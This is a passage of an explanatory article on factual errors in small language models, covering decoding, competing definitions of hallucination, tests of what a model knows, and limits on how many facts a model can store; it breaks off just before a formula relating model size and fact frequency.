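# Why small language models state false facts: knowledge, guessing, consistency and calibration

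## Factual errors in small language models: the basic concepts

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and software then picks one piece, appends it and repeats the step. Chatbots answer factual questions this way, and a false answer can read as fluently as a true one. Small language models, those with up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), often give false answers, and slightly rewording a question can change their answer. Most researchers call these fluent falsehoods hallucinations, though they disagree about how much the word should cover.

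Large models make the same sort of error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model of about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

### How a model turns a question into an answer

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Myanmar?" and each city name is one token. It might assign 0.5 to Yangon, the former capital, 0.3 to Naypyidaw, the current one, and 0.2 to Mandalay.

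A decoding rule turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token:

$$a_t = \arg\max_{v} P(v \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the question, *a* with the subscript *<t* stands for the tokens already produced, and *v* ranges over the vocabulary. Under this rule, the model in the example answers "Yangon" every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so ten runs would give Yangon about five times, Naypyidaw three times and Mandalay twice. With the same parameters, the model is therefore always wrong under the first rule and right about three times in ten under sampling.

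Temperature, written *T*, controls how random the sampling is. It reshapes the probabilities before the draw:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_w p(w)^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 0.5 the three cities get probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. At *T* = 2 they get 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As *T* approaches zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability, which is why most software treats a temperature of 0 as greedy decoding.

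Rewording the question works differently because it changes *x*, and therefore the probabilities. If the model assigns 0.40 to Naypyidaw and 0.38 to Yangon when asked "Which city is Myanmar's capital?", the greedy answer changes to Naypyidaw without any randomness.

Greedy decoding is also less repeatable in practice than in theory. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave New York City. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the sums very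 slightly because of rounding. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also traces similar differences to the number and version of the graphics processors. Such small differences can change a greedy choice only where two tokens are almost tied, but an unsure model may have many near-ties.

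The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes it, a model learns from massive amounts of text to predict the next token from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it may follow one quiz question with another. Researchers who test base models usually put a few solved examples before the question, so that an answer becomes the natural continuation. In the second stage, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses, often with human ratings of its output, to produce an instruction-tuned model. Neither kind of model has a separate table of facts, so it must answer a closed-book question, one asked without documents or web search, from its parameters alone.

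### What "small" means, and why people use small models

There is no agreed size limit for a small language model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. A finding about "small" models may therefore concern models several times larger than a phone can hold, so the actual size matters more than the label.

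Memory explains much of this. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Compressing it to four bits per parameter reduces that to about 4 gigabytes, which suits a laptop. Developers make smaller models for phones. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion parameters and Apple's on-device model at about 3 billion.

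The main attraction of small language models is that they need fewer resources. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model reduces delay, energy use and computation by a factor of 10 to 30 compared with serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Adapting a small model to a new task takes only a few hours on a graphics processor. A small model can also run offline, so private text need not leave the device. An offline device has no web search, so the facts stored in the model's parameters matter more.

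### Correct, consistent and confident

The table below shows how four imaginary models might answer five wordings of the Myanmar question under greedy decoding. The last row gives the average probability each model assigned to its own answers.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Myanmar? | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Mandalay | Naypyidaw |
| Which city is Myanmar's capital? | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Yangon | Yangon |
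| Name the capital city of Myanmar. | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Bago | Mandalay |
| Myanmar has which city as its capital? | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Yangon | Yangon |
| Can you tell me Myanmar's capital? | Naypyidaw | Yangon | Taunggyi | Bago |
| Average probability | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. A model is consistent if it keeps giving the same answer, either across rewordings of the question (paraphrase consistency) or across repeated random runs of the same wording (resampling consistency). Confidence is a number that represents how likely the answer is to be right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) describes the probability of the answer token as the simplest measure of confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy over many questions.

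Model A is consistently right but has low confidence, because Naypyidaw leads only narrowly under each wording. Model B is consistently wrong and very confident. Model C's answers change with the wording. Model D is right on the first wording by luck, which its high confidence does not reveal. A benchmark that used only the first wording would give A and D the same score.

Real models produce all four patterns. A model that consistently answers a question correctly under one prompt may still get it wrong under another. Simhi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland after showing it three solved examples, and it correctly answered "polar bear" in all six attempts. With one solved example and an instruction to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Among questions that the model had answered correctly six times out of six, this kind of change produced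 errors on 5.3% in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and on 11.9% in Natural Questions, a collection of questions people had typed into Google. The instruction to be truthful is probably not the cause, since the two prompts also differ in other ways and prompts without the instruction produced errors at similar rates. The model gave some of the wrong answers with high token probability, even though it could answer the same questions correctly when asked another way.

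*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) includes an example of both scattered and stable wrong answers. The researchers gave a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease to Llama3-8B, a base model, and to its instruction-tuned version, and shuffled the order of the options. The base model's choice varied, while the instruction-tuned model kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. One question cannot show that instruction tuning makes errors stable in general, but it does show that two models with the same score on a single wording can mislead a doctor in different ways, since a doctor who asked again would see the base model's answer change.

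Models' correct answers often depend on the wording of the prompt. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues found that accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between prompt formats, while the chosen answer changed on more than half of the questions. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, models scored 25–30%, but only 15–20% of answers were both correct and stable across prompts. Ganesh and colleagues class the remaining correct answers as random, because another prompt could just as easily have produced a false one.

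Some of these answers may reflect knowledge rather than luck. Ricco and colleagues sampled 150 responses to each of 200 questions from ten base models. When asked who received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2020, the same model sometimes named the World Food Programme, which is correct, and sometimes the climate panel IPCC and Al Gore, who had shared the 2007 prize. In their view, a model that produces several correct answers to a question arguably has the fact but sometimes fails to retrieve it. That is plausible for an answer as specific as the World Food Programme, but much less so for a yes/no question, where guessing alone would produce plenty of correct answers.

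### What counts as a hallucination

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any claim the source document did not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a document, researchers extended the term to fluent content that is factually wrong. Liu and colleagues propose a definition that covers all these uses, under which an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false relative to a stated reference. The reference may be a document, a database or the real world. For closed-book questions, it is the real world.

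This broad use of "hallucination" is common. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and Simhi and colleagues describe them as factually incorrect outputs. The broad use covers errors learned from bad data, invented details and failures to retrieve a fact the model has. It excludes abstentions, such as "I don't know", and correct answers, however the model reached them. Kalai and colleagues also mention a competing definition of hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a model that faithfully repeats a myth from its training text is not hallucinating.

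"Confabulation" comes from psychiatry, where it means filling a gap in memory with a false account, without intent to deceive. According to *Confabulation* (2024), one reason some writers prefer the word is that it does not suggest that a model perceives anything. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, made it a technical term for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change the answer. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They exclude consistent errors learned from false training data and systematic failures of reasoning, because these have other causes and their method cannot detect them. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic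 Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also uses the word for answers that conflict between runs.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give the same word, confabulation, nearly the opposite meaning. They use it for an error that no rewording, instruction or decoding setting corrects. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Both count as hallucinations if the model is confident, which here means only that the text contains no hedge. A bare "Yangon" therefore counts as confident even at a probability of 0.3.

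The rule about doubt has a large effect on the hallucination count. If a model never answers a question correctly and hedges under even one tested condition, the question doesn't count as a hallucination, even if the model ordinarily gives a false answer without hedging. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, first with prompts that asked only for an answer, and confabulations made up 36% of errors. When they added a prompt that allowed "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

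*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (Flouro and Chadwick, 2026) gives the narrowest definition. It uses "hallucination" only for cases where rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changes the model's answer under greedy decoding. It attributes stable wrong answers to bias or missing knowledge, and confident guessing to poor calibration. When asked for the largest planet, the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B gave Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and other answers, depending on the wording. A compressed version answered "the sun" six times out of ten. By this definition, the original model was hallucinating, even though one of its answers was right, while the compressed model's repeated answer was not a hallucination. Flouro and Chadwick work at SparseTech, which is developing the compression method and has a patent pending on it, so a definition based on instability also suits what the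 company offers.

Applied to the imaginary models, and assuming that none of them ever hedges, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Definition | Model B (always Yangon) | Model C (scattered, never right) | Model D (right on the first wording only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: any fluent falsehood | Hallucination | Hallucination | The four wrong answers are hallucinations |
| Farquhar and colleagues: confabulation | No | Yes | Yes, for the wrong answers |
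| Kim and colleagues: confident error | Hallucination (confabulation) | Hallucination (confabulation) | None, if the first wording is the default |
| Flouro and Chadwick: instability | No (bias) | Hallucination | Hallucination, with the right answer as part of the pattern |

From here on, "hallucination" means any fluent false statement of fact, whatever its cause. The narrow definitions are useful where different causes call for different remedies, but they don't suit the question of whether consistency can reveal errors. If "hallucination" meant instability, a consistency check would detect hallucinations by definition. Model B's confident mistake would not be counted, even though a person who reads "Yangon" is misinformed whether or not the model gives that answer consistently. A wrong answer that persists across rewordings or repeated runs is a stable error, and it counts as a hallucination.

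## What it means for a model to know a fact

Researchers have several ways to test whether a model knows a fact, and a model can pass one test and fail another on the same fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares these tests with philosophers' definitions of knowledge. Most of the definitions it reviews require a known statement to be both true and believed, so a false belief is not knowledge. A lucky guess isn't knowledge either. Crispin Sartwell argues that a guess is not a belief, because a belief has to fit with a person's other beliefs, while Robert Nozick argues that a guess has no justification.

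Fierro and colleagues applied the definitions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so by Sartwell's standard the model does not know that platypuses are mammals. J. L. Austin's looser definition requires only that a belief lead to mostly correct predictions, so by that standard the model does know that platypuses are mammals, since nearly all mammals bear live young. In a survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 54% of the philosophers and 31% of the computer scientists said that language models do not currently know anything.

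To measure what a model knows, researchers need a rule they can apply to thousands of facts. Four kinds of rule are common: the model answers correctly once, answers correctly under every rewording of the question, answers correctly in a given share of samples, or ranks the correct answer above wrong ones.

### Correct once, or correct under every rewording

The simplest test is to ask the model once and count the fact as known if the answer is correct. Petroni and colleagues used this test in 2019 with sentences for the model to complete, such as "The capital of Germany is __", and many researchers have since done the same. But Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and still complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg".

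A stricter test requires a correct answer under every rewording. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, ask four questions about each fact and sample eight answers to each at temperature 1. The grade of a question *q* is the share of its gradable answers that are correct:

$$g(q) = \frac{\text{correct answers}}{\text{correct answers} + \text{incorrect answers}}$$

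The model knows the fact if *g(q)* is above 0.5 for all four questions. If it answers them correctly 8, 7, 6 and 4 times out of 8, it does not know the fact, because 4 out of 8 is only 0.5. Two of the questions give the first part of the fact and ask for the second, and the other two do the reverse. For example, two might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and the other two which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

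Calderon and colleagues use an easier test for whether the model has stored the fact at all, which they call encoding the fact. They give the model the Wikipedia passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and ask it either to continue the text or to answer a question about it. They count the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's responses on either task are correct. A model can therefore encode a fact without knowing it. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter version neither encoded nor knew 85% of the 2,150 facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

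Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical comparisons between questions worded like the Wikipedia text and more natural rewordings, and found no significant difference. But the comparisons concern the overall distribution of grades, which can stay the same even if the model fails on different facts under each wording. Ganesh and colleagues' results on Med-HALT show that pattern.

### Correct in a share of samples

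A pass-or-fail test does not show how close a fact came to passing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort facts into four categories instead, to study the effects of training on unknown facts. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google base model and the middle of five sizes, on questions built from the database Wikidata. They wrote ten prompts for each question, each with four solved examples of the same kind. They took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5 from each prompt, for a total of 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

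| Category | Rule | Example question (correct answer) | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All 10 greedy answers are correct | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are correct, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is correct, but at least one sample is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
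| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

When asked about Scott McGrew, the model gave greedy answers such as "Film director" and "Actor". The correct answer, "Journalist", appeared only among the samples, so the fact is WeaklyKnown. If a hypothetical model were asked for the capital of Myanmar and 4 of its 10 greedy answers were Naypyidaw, the fact would be MaybeKnown, whatever the samples contained. It would be WeaklyKnown if no greedy answer were Naypyidaw but 3 of the 160 samples were, and Unknown if Naypyidaw never appeared.

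One correct sample is enough to move a fact from Unknown to WeaklyKnown, so chance affects the label. Suppose greedy decoding never produces the correct answer and each sample has a 1% chance of producing it. The chance that all 160 samples miss it, leaving the fact labelled Unknown, is 0.99^160, or about 20%. The opposite error can be even more likely. If a model has no information about someone's birth year and picks at random from 50 plausible years, it has a 96% chance of picking the right year at least once in 160 samples, and the fact then counts as WeaklyKnown.

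The categories predict later performance, although the evidence comes from only one model. Gekhman and colleagues trained copies of the model on different mixtures of other questions and stopped training each copy near its best performance. These copies answered 95–99% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 53–70% of MaybeKnown, 7–14% of WeaklyKnown and less than 2% of Unknown. The WeaklyKnown scores were much closer to the Unknown scores than to the MaybeKnown ones, as expected if many of the original correct answers to WeaklyKnown questions were lucky guesses.

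### Ranking the correct answer above wrong ones

A model may also store a fact that it rarely or never writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that covers this case. They collect correct and plausible but incorrect answers to a question, score every answer using information from the model, and form all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score:

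$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}$$

A *K* of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The full definition averages *K* over all rewordings of the question, but the experiment used one wording because of the cost.

*K* depends on how the researchers score the answers. External scores use only the model's token probabilities. The study tried three: the probability of producing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model writes "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether the answer is right from the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer. If the probe gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score, the model has what Gekhman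 and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

The study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, it collected the greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model judged which answers were correct. If the correct answer had not come up, it was added by hand. The probe was trained on separate questions, mostly ones the tested model had answered correctly.

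The probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The table shows Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine of the same name.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
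|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Sampled at temperature 1, Gemma would answer "BMW" about three times in four, yet the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. Its top score, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465, which gives that answer less than an even chance of being right. This doesn't affect *K*, which measures the order of the scores and not their size.

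In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This might be an effect of how the researchers trained the probe. Their examples of correct answers were greedy answers, which could have taught the probe to favour likely answers. That explanation is unlikely, though, because such a probe would have ranked these unsampled answers near the bottom.

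Hidden knowledge is of limited use to someone who wants an answer. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly on average, and using the probe to choose among sampled answers raised this to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates when sampling had missed it raised accuracy further, to 32.0%, but a user cannot do that without already having the answer.

### Four hard cases

A lucky guess passes the single-answer test because one answer doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A guess can also pass the sampling test, as with the birth year above, because one correct answer in 160 is enough for WeaklyKnown. Requiring a majority under every rewording rules out guesses that vary, but not consistent ones. A model that calls every composer named Giuseppe Italian will be right about Giuseppe Verdi under all rewordings and in every sample. It will probably rank "Italian" first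 as well, so it would pass all four tests even though it may not know Verdi's nationality. The best protection is to choose facts that are hard to guess, as *Inside-Out* did. Fierro and colleagues also mention a study by Biran and colleagues, who excluded facts that a model could still predict with critical parts of the input missing. For example, a model that still answers "Italian" when the question leaves out "Verdi" can produce the answer from the first name alone.

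A model can answer a question correctly on its own but get the same fact wrong when the question is part of a longer request. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters under greedy decoding. For each of 600 topics, it used five short questions and one long query that asked for the same five facts. For almost every model, the short and long answers were both right or both wrong for 73–78% of facts. For the remaining quarter or so, only one of the two answers was right, usually the short one. Only the two smallest models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 at 1 billion parameters, did not do better on short questions.

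Short and long answers count as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong, even when the answers differ. In one example, the correct dates were 264 to 241 BCE. The short answer was "264 to 243 BCE" and the long one was "264 to 241 AD", which counts as agreement because both are wrong. All 16 models got more facts wrong in both formats than right in both, so much of the agreement comes from wrong answers.

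Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Part of this drop could be because the later facts were harder. The comparison between formats is more reliable evidence because it uses the same fact in both. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that the model used more of the same internal components for the two answers when both were correct than when only one was. In four small Qwen models, a simple classifier could use this overlap to tell the two cases apart about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

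For such facts, the result of the single-answer test depends on the format. If the model fails in the long query, the test marks the fact as not known even though the model has stored it. Tests that use only short questions count the fact as known, even with many rewordings or samples, which misleads anyone who wants the model to write a biography. The *Inside-Out* ranking test has the same weakness because its questions are also short.

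A model may also retrieve a fact in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts the models had encoded. Twelve recalled these facts less often when the question reversed the order in the Wikipedia text, with GPT-5's recall falling from 82.9% to 74%. When the models only had to choose the right answer from four options, reversed questions were easier for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the link in both directions but cannot always retrieve it. This explanation fits the results better than a missing link would, although the models may also have found some answers by elimination.

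Here the sampling test can class the same fact as HighlyKnown in one direction and Unknown in the other. The "Unknown" is wrong if the model can recognise the answer. Calderon and colleagues test both directions and class the fact as not known. That is correct for reliable recall, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model lacks the fact, so they test encoding separately. The multiple-choice results suggest that a ranking test may well detect the fact, but *Inside-Out* tested only one direction.

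The last case is a stable false belief, such as the imaginary Model B's "Yangon". A model with such a belief never passes a test that requires correct answers, but it can pass one that checks only for consistency. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) describes an intuition behind many consistency methods, which is that a model knows a fact if it gives the same answer to equivalent wordings. By that standard, Model B would be counted as knowing the false claim that Yangon is the capital of Myanmar.

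However, correctness tests can obscure Model B's false belief. The sampling test would put its error in the Unknown category, together with questions on which a model gives a different wrong answer every time. Anyone repairing the model needs to tell these cases apart, because the first model has learned something false and the second may have learned nothing. The ranking test can even make a false belief look like substantial knowledge. If a model ranks Yangon first, the correct answer, Naypyidaw, second and three other cities below them, the correct answer wins three of its four pairs. *K* is then 0.75, although the model would give every user the answer Yangon.

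### Do tests for missing knowledge agree?

Developers also use tests of this kind to find knowledge gaps, for instance so that a model can say "I don't know" instead of guessing. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) checked six such methods by applying each to the same questions before and after changes that should not affect what a model knows: extra spaces, typos, answer options in a different order, or one simple solved example before the question. It tested six models, five with 1 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

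Counting how often the verdict stays the same can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose a method flags 40 of 1,000 questions as gaps, then flags 40 again after the options change places, with only 10 questions in common. It has given the same verdict on 94% of questions, yet the two runs disagree about most of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues therefore compute two overlaps, one for the questions flagged as gaps (*R*) and one for those accepted as known (*A*), where 1 and 2 are the two runs:

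$$\text{IoU}_{rej} = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}, \qquad \text{IoU}_{acc} = \frac{|A_1 \cap A_2|}{|A_1 \cup A_2|}$$

The paper's main score is the harmonic mean of the two overlaps, which is low if either is low. In the example, the overlaps are 10/70 and 930/990, so the score is about 0.25. The table gives the scores for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions.

| Method | The method flags a gap if | Score after shuffling the options | Score after adding a solved example |
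|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | the answer's probability is below a threshold | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | the model's own rating is below a threshold | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Hidden-state classifier | a trained classifier predicts one | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| None of the above | the model chooses this extra option | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| More information | the model replies that it needs more information | 0.79 | 0.09 |
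| Self-reflection | the model judges its own answer wrong | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The drop from 0.79 to 0.09 for the "more information" method probably comes from the solved example, where the reply is that no further information is needed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model copies that reply.

Different methods also disagree with each other. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, pairs of methods agreed on 51–88% of questions. High agreement can arise by chance, since two unrelated methods that each accept 90% of questions would agree on 82% of them. For Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday situations, some pairs agreed on only 7%. Using larger models did not solve the problem. The "none of the above" method was most consistent in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and less consistent in the 70-billion-parameter one.

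Some of the inconsistency comes from poorly chosen thresholds. The automatic procedure sometimes set them as high as 0.98, which flags almost everything, or as low as 0.01, which flags almost nothing. Replacing such values with 0.5 raised the stated-confidence method's score on HellaSwag with shuffled options from 0.05 to 0.48, which is still poor.

Zhao and colleagues assume that reordering the answer options does not change what a model knows, so they blame the method if its result changes. This is only partly fair, because shuffling also changed many of the models' answers, and a method that measures confidence in an answer may be right to give a different result for a different answer. Multiple-choice questions may also exaggerate the effect, since a question without options has no order to shuffle. Even so, a method whose result changes after a typo cannot establish that a fact is missing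 from the model.

This weakens any plain claim that a fact is "unknown" to a model. A model that fails to produce an answer under some conditions may produce it under others. In *Inside-Out*, the probe found a correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples on 9% of questions, all of which would fail a sampling test. The encoding test may also miss facts that a model has stored. When Calderon and colleagues let large models reason before answering, the models correctly answered questions about 5–20% of the facts that had failed that test, though they may have inferred or guessed some of the answers.

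The claim is much safer if it concerns only what a model can produce. PaLM 2-S still failed on nearly all the facts in the Unknown category after further training on other questions. The Unknown label does not show that a fact is absent from the parameters, and the result could change with the prompts, the number of samples or the direction of the question. From here on, "known" and "unknown" refer to a named test.

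## Why small models lack so many facts

Small models lack facts mainly because they have less room to store them and because most facts appear too rarely in the training text. The gaps are mostly among less common facts, which make up most of what there is to know. Small models usually recall very common facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled world capitals and official languages at least 85% of the time.

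### How many facts fit in a model

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured storage by training models on biographies of invented people, so that the exact amount of information in the text, in bits, was known. One bit can specify a choice between two equally likely options, so a value drawn from *D* equally likely options takes log₂ *D* bits. A university from a list of 300 takes about 8 bits, and a birth date from 67,200 possible dates takes about 16. Excluding the name, a whole biography takes 47.6 bits, which cover birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender.

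Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on text that contained only biographies. They worked out how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it assigned to the correct details. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, storage peaked at slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and no model exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

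Much longer training does not seem to raise this limit. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts, repeating each fact as many as 40,000 times. On the larger sets of facts, the smallest models that could memorise everything stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter. Basareh and colleagues argue that models can store far more than earlier experiments suggested, because the number of facts grew much faster than the number of parameters outside the embedding table. But this table holds a list of numbers for each token, and every name in their data was a separate token, so the table grew with the facts and held 99% of the parameters in the largest test. If we count all parameters, the result is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports about 3.6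 bits per parameter, but for random sequences of tokens instead of facts.

At 2 bits per parameter, the most facts a model can hold is

$$F_{\max} = \frac{2P}{b}$$

where *P* is the number of parameters and *b* the number of bits per fact. A 1-billion-parameter model can store 2 billion bits. If each fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one answer from about a million equally likely ones, the limit is 100 million facts. Simpler facts take less room. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, which would raise the limit to about 220 million.

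That is still less than Wikipedia contains. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, used a language model to extract 312.7 million facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. At 20 bits each, these would take up 6.3 billion bits, about three times the limit for a 1-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model could hold them all in theory. This estimate is rough, since articles repeat each other's facts and related facts can share storage.

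Real models fall well short of the limit. They need some of their parameters for grammar, reasoning and following instructions, and few facts appear 1,000 times in their training text. At 1 bit per parameter, the model could store 50 million facts instead of 100 million.

The rest of the training text matters even more. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the text with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored as little as one-twentieth of the useful information they stored without the extra text. A 20-fold loss would leave a 1-billion-parameter model room for only about 2.5 million facts. Extra text that repeated biographies of the same 1,000 people did no harm. Web text contains both kinds of material, so the loss in a real model is probably somewhere in between.

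Compressing a model can further reduce how much knowledge it stores. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits, as people often do to run a model on a laptop, cut capacity to about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, and a better one might lose less knowledge.

A model may also store a fact in a form that it cannot use to answer questions. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single fixed wording of each biography could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about it. Calderon and colleagues found a similar gap between encoding a fact and knowing it.

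### Rare facts and the long tail

Researchers call the huge number of rarely mentioned facts the long tail. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues showed that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the person or thing being asked about. That year, Mallen and colleagues introduced PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure, and found that models were reliable only on the famous ones. Neither study gave a single formula for the combined effect of frequency and model size.

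Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Predictable Confabulations*, based on how well models recall academic references. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, which has 8.6 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, which has 32. The models produced 8,913 references for evaluation. All the models ran at temperature 0 except the reasoning models, which do not accept a temperature setting.

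SourceVerify, an automated service, scored each reference by comparing it with scholarly databases. Matching details raise the score and contradictory ones lower it, and the title and identifier count more than the year or journal. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. Another language model scored the reference's relevance to the topic. The reference's quality, from 0 to 1, is the product of the two scores.

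Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so he has a financial interest in it. His co-authors checked the service without using his ratings, and it agreed with human reviewers on 94.4% of 301 ratings. In every disagreement, the service had failed to confirm a real paper, so its mistakes make the models look slightly worse than they are.

### A formula for size and frequency

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to their average quality on each topic:

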